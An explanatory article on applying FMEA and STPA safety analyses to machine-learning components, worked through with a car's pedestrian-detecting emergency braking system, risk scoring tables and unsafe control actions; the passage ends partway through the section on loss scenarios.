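# STPA and FMEA for machine-learning systems: how the two safety analyses work, what each misses, and how they can be combined

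## Why are machine-learning components hard to fit into a safety analysis?

Engineers use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out, before an accident, how a system could hurt someone. In FMEA, the older method, analysts list the ways each part or process step can fail and rank them. In STPA, they draw the system as a set of human and technical controllers and look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked. Engineers devised both methods for systems that people had specified and built piece by piece. A machine-learning (ML) component fits neither method well because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

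This kind of work is called hazard analysis, and its purpose is to improve the design while it is still easy to change. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes the usual order. Engineers start from the whole system and identify the dangerous situations it could get into. They then look for the causes, estimate the risk from likelihood and severity, and derive requirements that lower the risk. For example, they might require a second sensor to make a dangerous situation less likely, or an airbag to reduce the damage it does.

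In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that safety work on a finished design tends to become a formality, because by then nobody wants to find a serious problem. Her example is the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, its assessors had concentrated on showing that it was safe rather than looking for features that made it unsafe.

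### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. Their analysis should focus on the release because they do control that.

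A part or step fails when it does not do what its specification requires. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners not to list "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. The hazard is that the car comes too close to something, which can happen even when the brakes work perfectly.

Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a different property, and Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) opens its case against older methods with an accident that shows the difference, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs registered touchdown. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and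 cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their specifications.

A part can also be unreliable but safe. A railway air brake engages when the pressure in its pipe drops, so a leaky pipe makes the train keep stopping. *Engineering a Safer World* gives a human example, in which operators prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that doesn't suit the circumstances.

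A component can fail only relative to a requirement, which matters a lot for machine learning. In an example from Leveson's book, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. Leveson points out that if nobody has stated or assumed a requirement, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable.

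### The two methods

A US military procedure of 1949 set out an early form of FMEA, and reliability engineers developed the method during the 1950s to study malfunctions in weapons and other equipment. NASA's contractors were using it by the early 1960s, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. An analyst supposes that one part has failed in a particular way, usually with everything else working, and follows the effects up to the whole system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for finding unsafe system states.

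STPA is a hazard analysis developed by Leveson and her colleagues at MIT. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) objected that the usual accident models concentrate on failure events in a static design, and so account poorly for software errors, complicated human decisions and the gradual decline in safety in an organisation. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system within certain limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not anything breaks. STPA is based on STAMP and works from the top down, starting with the losses.

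In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson, who invented the rival method STPA, concludes that FMEA is "not appropriate for safety analysis". This seems too strong. In 2026 she still counts broken components among the causes of accidents, and these are what an FMEA is meant to find. But her argument does show that an FMEA alone would have missed the Mars Polar Lander problem unless somebody had thought to treat normal sensor noise as a failure.

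### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient system for trying both methods because it is small and common. In many cars, it relies on a neural network, a model with a very large number of numerical weights adjusted by training, to interpret the road. For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source version that runs only in a simulator and brakes for pedestrians on country roads. They published its complete safety argument along with the code. The example here is a production car that has a roughly similar braking system, a driver, and a team at the manufacturer that keeps improving the detector.

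| Element | What it does | What it tells the others |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Takes ten images a second of the road ahead | Sends the images to the detector |
| Pedestrian detector (the ML component) | Locates people in each image | Sends the tracker a box around each person, with a confidence score |
| Tracker | Links the boxes from one image to the next; uses radar to measure distance and speed | Sends the brake controller each person's position and the time left before a collision |
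| Brake controller | Compares that time with a fixed threshold | Commands full braking; warns the driver |
| Brakes | Slow the car | Report the car's speed and deceleration to the brake controller |
| Driver | Steers, accelerates and brakes, with or without a warning | Gives pedal and steering inputs to the car; reports missed pedestrians and false alarms to the manufacturer |
| Retraining team | Collects images and reports from cars on the road, and retrains the detector | Sends a new version of the detector to every car |

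SMIRK differs from the car above in that its radar runs first, and the network has to recognise a pedestrian only where the radar has already found an object less than four seconds from a collision. In the car above, the detector runs first, so a person it draws no box around never reaches the tracker.

The system can go badly wrong in two ways, which Borg and colleagues call the missed pedestrian and ghost braking. In a risk workshop, they graded a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, a hard stop for something that isn't a pedestrian, is somewhat less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. In Leveson and Thomas's stricter vocabulary, a missed pedestrian is the cause of a hazard, and the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a person on the road. With ghost braking, the hazard is that the car brakes hard,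 without need, in front of other traffic.

Both problems also occur outside the simulator. A US rule issued in 2024 requires new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. It cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-press report on the same proposal, describes truck drivers' complaints about false emergency braking for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a curve. These are complaints rather than measurements, and they concern trucks rather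 than cars, but they match the pattern that the SMIRK workshop predicted.

### What goes wrong with a learned part

The first difficulty is specifying what the component must do. Engineers can write down how much force the brakes must produce at a given pressure, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, which is why they trained a network for the detector. Molloy and McDermid write that developers do not explicitly specify the function of such a component; the model learns it.

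Engineers can set performance targets for a machine-learning component. Borg and colleagues first require SMIRK's network to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away. They then quantify this as at least 93% accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. Suppose the network misses a woman 30 metres ahead, with a collision less than four seconds away. This violates the first requirement but may fall within the 7% of misses that the second allows. An FMEA analyst deciding what counts as a failure therefore gets a different answer depending on which requirement they use.

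The car industry calls the second case a functional insufficiency, meaning that a part works as built, but what it was built to do is not good enough for the situation. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in particular.

A machine-learning component may need no special safety requirements under one standard and still prove hazardous under another. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through such a case at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Their system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and a learned perception component judges whether the road is suitable. Under ISO 26262, they graded unintended activation as "quality management", which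 carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they considered what happens when the component wrongly accepts a road even though nothing has malfunctioned, and found a hazard that could cause severe injury. This is a worked example, not a field result, and it assumes for the sake of argument that the remaining risk is too high. It still shows a real gap between the standards, since a team that used only ISO 26262 would have stopped before finding this hazard.

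Another difficulty is that the detector's errors come from its input, not from wear. Seals perish and wires corrode at different times in different cars, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from experience, and a backup part is useful. But if the detector misses a man in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it will miss him again given the same image, and so will the detector in every other car with the same version. A second copy of the network would not help. Leveson and Thomas argue more generally that engineers can calculate the probability of a failure only if failures are random, and that software failures are not.

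Because its inputs vary randomly, a detector does have an error rate of a sort, and SMIRK's 7% limit depends on it. But that rate depends on the detector's surroundings as well as the detector itself. In an invented example, a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% in the dark. If one encounter in ten happens in the dark, it misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% overall, which is within the limit. In a place with long winter nights, where half the encounters happen in the dark, the same detector misses 11%, which is above the limit.

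Conditions missing from the training data are harder to assess, because nobody has a figure for them to use in the risk calculation. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models often generalise poorly beyond their training data and are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in it. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence in the situations where engineers would most like to rely on it. SMIRK has a separate check that rejects images unlike its training data, which helps prevent ghost braking but cannot detect a pedestrian that the network has missed.

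All this affects FMEA more than STPA, because an FMEA normally scores how often each failure occurs, while STPA uses no failure rates. But STPA has a related problem, because its analysts have to name the contexts in which a command, or the lack of one, is dangerous. They can easily name "a pedestrian is ahead and the brakes do not come on", but the particular mix of clothing, light and background that causes it is hard to name in advance, and engineers often learn of it only from a test or a crash.

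Retraining also makes a machine-learning component hard to analyse. A brake calliper stays the same part until someone replaces it, but new software can change a car's behaviour overnight, as Molloy and McDermid observe, and the driver may not notice until it matters. Because every image passes through the same weights, a detector retrained on more night scenes can start to make mistakes in daylight scenes that the previous version handled correctly. Test results, occurrence scores and explanations of past errors apply to one version of the detector, so the team has to find out which of them still hold for the next.

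Finally, the detector can't be usefully divided into components. Leveson and Thomas explain that studying a system's components one at a time works only if each behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system, and if no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect them. A hydraulic brake comes close enough to meeting these conditions. Its pump, lines, callipers and pads each have their own job, and an analyst can ask what happens when any one of them stops doing it.

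SMIRK's network has a "backbone" that extracts features from the image, a "neck" that combines them at different scales, and a "head" that outputs a bounding box and class for each object. The network locates and classifies objects in a single pass, and none of its layers is specifically for recognising legs, dark coats or people at dusk. An FMEA analyst can therefore either give the whole network one line in the worksheet, which is too coarse to suggest a remedy, or go through the weights, which have no separate functions that could fail.

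STPA analysts have an easier start, because they can draw the detector as a single box that sends information to the brake controller. They can record that the detector did not report a pedestrian, so the controller did not brake. To find out why the detector failed, they can examine the training data and test results, but they can interpret very little of what happens inside the network.

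## How does Failure Mode and Effects Analysis work?

An FMEA produces a worksheet. Each row describes one way something can fail, with its effect, its cause and the tests that might catch it, and assigns the combination a priority. A team drawn from several departments fills in the rows, decides which ones need work, and rescores those rows once the work is done. Barsalou (2022) notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that a worksheet can have hundreds of rows. Much of the argument about FMEA is about how to rank them.

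### Design, process and system FMEA

In a design FMEA, engineers go through the functions of a product and identify how each could fail because of its design. In a process FMEA, they do the same for the steps in making the product. A system FMEA covers an entire system. For the camera in the braking example, a design FMEA might include a lens that fogs up in cold weather, and a process FMEA might include a worker mounting the camera at the wrong angle. A system FMEA might cover what the whole car does if the images stop arriving. The labels overlap a little because engineers also carry out design FMEAs on complete systems.

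The design FMEA comes before the process FMEA. An FMEA is less useful if it starts once the production line is running. Teams often start from an old worksheet for a similar product, which saves time and keeps the lessons of earlier problems, but Barsalou warns against copying its scores.

### Filling in a row

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, describes a design FMEA in seven steps. In the first three, the team sets the scope, divides the system into elements and the interfaces between them, and gives each element its functions. In the last four, it identifies possible failures, scores them, acts on the worst and documents the results.

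VDA and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American body, jointly published the car industry's main FMEA manual in 2019. The Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a list of official corrections to that manual, recommends that a function be written as a verb followed by a noun and describe something measurable. For the pedestrian detector, that might be "locate pedestrians".

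The team can derive failure modes from the function, which may not happen at all, happen only some of the time, or happen when it shouldn't. For example, the detector can miss a person, find her in one image but not the next, or draw a box where there is no one. VDA warns that an FMEA can't guarantee completeness, because it covers only the systems, processes and functions that the team knew about at the time.

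The effect of a failure appears one level above the element under study and the cause lies one level below, so the column an event goes in depends on which element the team is analyzing. "The detector misses a pedestrian" is a failure mode in an analysis of the detector, a cause in an analysis of the whole car, and an effect in an analysis of the training data. A neural network has no useful parts one level down, so the team has to look for many causes of the detector's failures in its training data.

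Each row then gets three scores from 1 to 10:

- **Severity** rates the effect. A 10 might mean that the failure could endanger someone without warning, and a 1 that nobody would notice it.
- **Occurrence** rates how often the cause is likely to arise, given what the team already does to prevent it.
- **Detection** rates how hard it is for the existing tests and inspections to catch the cause or the failure mode.

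A high detection score means that the fault is hard to catch, so the scale is easy to misread. Some published descriptions reverse it. Barsalou does so in one sentence, but his examples use the scale correctly, giving an excellent detection measure a score of 2.

In a design FMEA, detection also refers to tests before production, not to anything the car does on the road. For example, the corrected handbook gives a 7 to a new, unproven test run early enough for engineers to change the production tools. A supplement for cars in use, FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response"), scores how often the fault arises on the road and how well the car or driver can notice it and respond. If nothing monitors the fault, or the response comes too late to prevent the hazard, the monitoring score is 10. In the braking example, no other part of the car looks for a person the detector has missed, so a missed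 pedestrian would get a 10 for monitoring unless the team can count on the driver to notice in time.

### Two rows for the pedestrian detector

Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a Risk Priority Number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the failure modes that have the highest RPNs. Here are two rows for the detector, with invented scores.

| Column | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
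|---|---|---|
| Function | Locate pedestrians | Locate pedestrians |
| Failure mode | The detector misses a pedestrian at dusk | The detector reports a pedestrian who is not there |
| Effect | The car does not brake and hits the person | The car brakes hard in front of other traffic |
| Severity | 10 | 7 |
| Cause | Too few dusk scenes in the training data | Too few scenes with shadows and roadside objects in the training data |
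| Occurrence | 4 | 6 |
| Existing test | Track tests, mostly in daylight | Test drives on a fixed set of roads |
| Detection | 6 | 6 |
| RPN | 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 | 7 × 6 × 6 = 252 |

The severity scores keep the SMIRK workshop's order, but another team might score them differently. The handbook's severity table for process FMEAs gives a 10 to anything that affects the safe operation of the vehicle or other vehicles, and a car that stops suddenly in traffic arguably does. With a severity of 10, ghost braking would have an RPN of 360.

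The team now chooses actions and gives each one an owner and a deadline. Suppose it adds dusk scenes to the training data and dusk runs to the track tests. If these work, the occurrence score for a missed pedestrian might fall to 3 and the detection score to 4, for a new RPN of 10 × 3 × 4 = 120. Severity stays at 10 because hitting an undetected pedestrian would cause just as much harm as before.

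Lowering the severity usually requires changing the concept. Barsalou gives the example of a university that used an FMEA to assess new housing. One failure mode was high renovation costs, with a severity of 7. The planners switched to interior rooms with layouts that were easy to change, and the severity fell to 3.

After this, the team should update the worksheet whenever the product changes or customers report a problem. Every retraining of the detector counts as a product change.

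### What is wrong with multiplying the scores?

The RPN ranks ghost braking above hitting a pedestrian, by 252 to 240. Both rows have the same detection score, so the order depends on severity times occurrence, which is 7 × 6 for ghost braking and 10 × 4 for hitting a pedestrian. These scores are ordinal, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 9, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. The team could relabel the top step as 11 without changing what any of the scores mean. Hitting a pedestrian would then have an RPN of 11 × 4 × 6 = 264 and rank first. The team can't learn much about the car from a ranking that changes when somebody renames a step.

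Occurrence scores have the same problem. If a score of 4 stood for one journey in 10,000 and a 6 for one in 500, the cause of ghost braking would arise twenty times as often as the cause of the missed pedestrian, but the formula would treat it as only one and a half times as frequent. Similarly, a fall in the RPN from 240 to 120 doesn't mean that the new dusk scenes and tests have halved the risk.

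*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Franceschini and Galetto had already objected in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (2001) that turning a team's qualitative ratings into numbers is arbitrary, and they proposed a way to rank failures without doing so.

Very different risks can also get the same RPN. A failure that threatens someone's life but rarely gets past the tests (10 × 6 × 2) has an RPN of 120. So does a blemish that customers hardly notice and no test covers (2 × 6 × 10).

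Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 different values, as the trade magazine Quality Digest points out. No RPN can be 11 or 13, for instance, because a product of numbers up to 10 can't have a prime factor above 7. No RPN falls between 900 and 1,000 either, while 24 combinations give an RPN of 120. The ties do more harm than the gaps because they can give a life-threatening failure the same RPN as a cosmetic one, whereas the gaps by themselves still leave enough values to rank a few hundred rows.

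The RPN still has some use despite these objections. If one row scores at least as high as another on all three scales, and higher on at least one, it always has the higher RPN, even if the steps on each scale are renumbered in the same order. The ranking can change with the numbering when one row scores higher on one scale and lower on another, as with these two.

Careful teams didn't rely on the RPN alone. Under the older practice, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN, according to a Quality Digest article on the 2019 handbook. A team that followed this rule would have given the missed pedestrian attention even though ghost braking had a slightly higher RPN. Some organisations leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence, but ghost braking still ranks first here, by 42 to 40.

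The RPN works worst when a customer makes suppliers act on every row above a fixed value, a practice that Barsalou advises against. If the threshold were 100, a team could improve its tests until the detection score for the missed pedestrian fell from 6 to 2, which would lower the RPN to 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. The row would then need no further action, even though the cause would be as common as before.

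### Action Priority

The 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a lookup table. The American and German manuals before it had differed so much that suppliers had to write separate FMEAs for different customers. The new table gives each row an Action Priority (AP) of High, Medium or Low, with the most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, reproduce the part for severities of 9 and 10:

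| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If a row is rated High, the team must improve the prevention or detection measures, or else document why the existing ones are enough. The handbook recommends the same for a Medium row, and any action on a Low row is optional.

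The missed pedestrian, with scores of 10, 4 and 6, is rated High. It would still be High with a detection score of 2, though its RPN would drop to 80. The table also separates the two failures that shared an RPN of 120, rating the threat to life High and the blemish Low. Action Priority therefore fixes two faults of the RPN, because it doesn't multiply ordinal scores or let a trivial failure reach the top of the list just because it is hard to detect.

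But it doesn't show whether the team should start with the missed pedestrian or ghost braking. Ghost braking, with scores of 7, 6 and 6, is also High in the version of the table that Barsalou prints. The table doesn't rank rows within a level, so a team with eighty High rows still has to decide which to tackle first.

A small change in one score can also change the AP sharply. After the retraining and the extra tests, the missed pedestrian has scores of 10, 3 and 4, which makes it Low, but an occurrence score of 4 instead of 3 would make it High. A one-point disagreement between analysts can therefore decide whether the team has to do anything more about a failure that could kill someone. Panyukov and colleagues stress that AP ranks the need for action, not the level of risk, so someone who reads "Low" as "low risk" could badly misjudge this row.

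AP and the RPN often disagree. Panyukov and colleagues find that a row can have a High AP with an RPN of only 54, or a Low AP with an RPN as large as 210. They also try to measure the weight of each score by converting High, Medium and Low to 9, 3 and 1 and adding them up. On this measure, detection has a quarter of the weight of severity. I wouldn't put much trust in the exact fraction, because the RPN's critics object to much the same arithmetic.

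Whether AP saves work depends on what a company does with its Medium rows. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores, of which 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. AP rated only 3,199 combinations High, but High and Medium together slightly outnumbered those with an RPN of at least 100. Real worksheets don't contain random scores, so a company whose failures are mostly minor would get quite different proportions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, added AP to its FMEA standard in 2021, but Barsalou notes that the standard still lets engineers use either AP or the RPN.

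### One failure at a time

Whichever ranking a team uses, it fills in each row assuming that everything else works. Under typical ground rules, only one failure mode exists at a time, and every input to the item being analyzed is present and normal. In the missed-pedestrian row, the camera delivers a proper image and the brakes are ready to stop the car. In the ghost-braking row, the tracker and the brake controller respond correctly to a false report.

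Assuming that each failure happens alone keeps the work manageable. A worksheet with 200 failure modes has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three, too many for any team to discuss. The assumption also makes each row easy to follow, because the effect comes from the one failure in that row. However, the team doesn't consider failures that need several events to happen together, which Barsalou lists as a weakness of the method.

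The assumption is awkward to apply to people. If the driver counts as working, she is watching the road and may well brake for the pedestrian herself, in which case the severity is far below 10. Analysts arrive at a 10 by scoring the worst effect, which here means assuming that she is looking away, so the row includes a second failure even if nobody records it.

Some FMEA procedures make an exception for hidden failures. If a part can fail unnoticed while the system carries on safely, the analysts then assume a second failure as well. To analyse combinations more fully, engineers use fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to the sets of failures that could cause it. According to Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for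 the Minuteman missile because engineers had no method for analysing all the possible combinations of failures.

One of the laboratory's original examples is a hot-water tank that bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and the gas also fails to shut off. In an FMEA, the relief valve would have its own row, which would cover the valve failing while everything else works. In that case, the gas would shut off and the tank would not burst.

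## How does Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis work?

Analysts use STPA to look for inadequate control, whether or not anything has failed, whereas they use fault trees to show how failures combine. In STPA, they first name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Next they list the commands that could be dangerous, and finally they explain how each could come about.

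### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the Tupolev's stayed shut until switches detected weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still shut, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

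In STPA, a controller is a person, team, program or model that issues commands, called control actions. It chooses them by rules called its control algorithm. For a person, these rules come from training, procedures and past experience. The choice also depends on the controller's process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls and the surroundings. Feedback keeps that picture up to date. In Moscow, two process models were wrong at once. The reverser logic treated the aircraft as still flying, while the pilots believed the reversers were open.

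STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, also covers component failures, which can result from problems in the control loop around the component. At the University of Graz, for example, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals might have survived this, but Leveson and Thomas think it is better to give the pilots the missing feedback.

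Leveson and Thomas use the word "control" broadly enough to cover a backup pump, a maintenance procedure, a government regulation or an insurance policy.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

For the braking example, the first step could produce this list:

- **L-1:** Death or serious injury
- **L-2:** Damage to the car or to other property
- **H-1:** The car does not keep a safe distance from a person or object [L-1, L-2]
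- **H-2:** The car brakes hard, without need, in front of other traffic [L-1, L-2]

The brackets list the losses each hazard can cause. H-1 comes almost unchanged from the handbook's list of hazards for cars. H-2 is a narrower version of another hazard on that list, which is that the car exceeds safe limits of speed or force for its surroundings.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe" when describing them. "The car brakes unsafely," for example, doesn't specify which condition the engineers have to prevent.

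The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, a condition that the system must meet. H-1 becomes "the car must keep a safe distance from people and objects", and H-2 becomes "the car must not brake hard unnecessarily in front of other traffic". They can also write constraints for when prevention fails, such as "if the car gets too close to a person, it must reduce the force of any impact". These constraints don't specify components such as a camera or a neural network, so the engineers can still choose a second sensor or a lower top speed.

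### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a model of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, so a controller's height shows its authority. The diagram shows functional relationships rather than physical connections. The analysts can start with one controller, one control action and the process being controlled.

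In the braking example, the brakes are at the bottom, the brake controller is above them, and the driver is above the brake controller. A second line runs from the driver directly to the brakes. The detector and the tracker supply the brake controller with information. The retraining team is above the detector because the team decides which version of the detector runs in the cars.

| Controller | Control actions | Information it needs | Where the information comes from |
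|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | Command full braking; warn the driver | Whether a person is ahead, how soon the car would hit them, whether the driver is already braking | Tracker; speed and deceleration from the brakes |
| Driver | Brake, accelerate, steer | What is on the road, what the brake controller is doing | View of the road; warnings; the feel of the car |
| Retraining team | Release a new version of the detector | Which people and objects the current version gets wrong | Images from cars; drivers' reports |

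The analysts fill in the last two columns by working out what information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities, then looking for a source. This can expose gaps before the main analysis begins. The brake controller receives the car's deceleration, but no signal showing whether the driver has pressed the pedal. The retraining team relies partly on reports from drivers, who will hardly ever report a missed pedestrian if they didn't notice the miss.

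The drawing also shows two controllers acting on the same brakes. Leveson and Thomas warn that this can make it unclear which one is responsible and encourage each to make assumptions about the other. For example, a driver who trusts the system might brake later than she used to.

An arrow on the diagram means only that a command can be sent down that path. The driver can ignore a warning, and a report from the driver can get lost.

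### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that, given or withheld in a particular context, leads to a hazard. In the third step, the analysts go through every control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. These are some of the results for the brake controller's command to brake:

| Type | What the brake controller does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
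| Not given | Does not command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed | H-1 |
| Given | Commands full braking while the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | Commands full braking more than a set time after the car begins closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Stops braking while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian | H-1 |

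Leveson and Thomas call the list of four types provably complete, but a team can still overlook a context in which one of them applies. The "given" type also includes giving the wrong amount, such as braking too gently.

A full UCA has five parts. Here is the first row again, with more of its context:

| Part | UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Controller | The brake controller |
| Type | does not give |
| Control action | the command for full braking |
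| Context | while the car is closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed and the driver is not braking |
| Hazard | [H-1] |

The context has to describe the real state of the road and the car. "The brake controller does not brake when its process model shows a clear road" is a poor UCA because it includes a cause, which analysts identify in the fourth step. "The brake controller does not brake, resulting in a collision" is also poor because it gives the outcome but leaves out the circumstances.

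UCA-1 stays on the list even if the driver would usually brake in time. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas don't let analysts drop a UCA because a safeguard exists. They reason that nobody would design a brake controller to ignore pedestrians just because there is a driver in the car.

Analysts write UCAs for people and teams in the same form. For example, a UCA for the retraining team is "the retraining team releases a new version of the detector while that version misses more people at dusk than the current one [H-1]". The analysts then turn each UCA into a constraint on its controller. From UCA-1, they would write that the brake controller must command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian at an unsafe speed and the driver is not braking.

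### Generating the contexts

Discussion can miss contexts that nobody thinks of. Thomas proposes a more systematic procedure that writes each UCA as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and C is the context. He starts with two types, given and not given. The context is a combination of values for the variables that matter to the hazards, and each variable has a short list of possible values.

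His example is a controller for train doors. Its variables include whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. The command to open the doors can be safe or unsafe depending on these variables. Opening the doors while the train is moving leads to a hazard, and so does leaving them shut when the train has stopped in an emergency.

For the brake controller, suppose the variables are an object ahead (yes, no or unknown), the closing speed (safe or unsafe) and the driver braking (yes or no). This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. The controller can give or withhold the command in each context, so there are 24 cases to judge. The table below shows the two judgements for each context side by side.

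| Object ahead | Closing speed | Driver braking | Hazard if the controller brakes | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unsafe | No | None | H-1 |
| Yes | Unsafe | Yes | None | H-1 |
| Yes | Safe | No | H-2 | None |
| Yes | Safe | Yes | H-2 | None |
| No | Unsafe | No | H-2 | None |
| No | Unsafe | Yes | H-2 | None |
| No | Safe | No | H-2 | None |
| No | Safe | Yes | H-2 | None |
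| Unknown | Unsafe | No | H-2 | H-1 |
| Unknown | Unsafe | Yes | H-2 | H-1 |
| Unknown | Safe | No | H-2 | None |
| Unknown | Safe | Yes | H-2 | None |

The H-2 entries assume the worst case, with another vehicle close behind. The second row includes H-1 because the driver may be braking too gently. If the team defined "driver braking" as braking hard enough to stop, it could remove H-1 from that row and from the matching "unknown" row.

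Of the 24 combinations, 14 lead to a hazard and become UCAs. A computer can generate all 24, so the engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. They can also merge rows because, for example, a closing speed means nothing without an object, and the driver's braking never changes whether a combination in this table is hazardous. The 12 contexts reduce to four: a safe closing speed, and an unsafe closing speed with an object, no object or an unknown object ahead.

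The rows with an unknown object are the most useful ones. "Unknown" describes the controller's information rather than the road, so it breaks the handbook's rule about contexts, but it reveals a conflict. Thomas gives a formal test for this. Let HP(C) mean that giving the command in context C leads to a hazard, HNP(C) that withholding it does, and R(C) that the specification requires the command. A safe specification has to satisfy two conditions in every context:

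- HP(C) ⇒ not R(C)
- HNP(C) ⇒ R(C)

If HP(C) and HNP(C) are both true, no specification can satisfy both conditions. This happens when the car is closing fast on something that may or may not be a person. Software can find such a conflict, but engineers have to resolve it by changing the design. In Thomas's train example, the conflict arises when there is a fire while the train is moving, and one solution is to let passengers escape into the next carriage. For the car, engineers might add another sensor or have the car slow gently while the detector's output is uncertain.

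The number of rows grows quickly. Because H-2 involves other traffic, the team should add whether a vehicle is close behind (yes, no or unknown), which gives 36 contexts and 72 rows. Adding whether the driver is steering away (yes or no) brings the total to 144 rows, and adding whether the road is slippery (yes, no or unknown) brings it to 432. These rows cover only one command from one controller, and they don't yet cover whether the command might come too early or too late.

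Choosing variables from the hazards keeps the table from growing even faster. Darkness, for example, doesn't need a column, because a car must brake for a pedestrian day or night. Darkness can cause the controller not to brake, so it belongs in the fourth step. Thomas describes the generated list as a superset of the real UCAs, but this can be true only for UCAs that the chosen variables can express. If nobody had thought of the lorry behind, the table would have left it out.

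### Loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain what could cause a UCA or stop a safe command from being carried out. They work backwards from the UCA, first to the controller and then to the information it uses. For UCA-1, the obvious scenario is a wrong process model. A woman is crossing at dusk, the detector draws no box around her, and the brake controller's process model shows a clear road.

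Leveson and Thomas would call this scenario unfinished, because it doesn't explain why the information was wrong. The analysts have to trace the error back to the training data, which contain too few scenes at dusk, and then to the retraining team, which didn't know this. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI partly because learned models are opaque.

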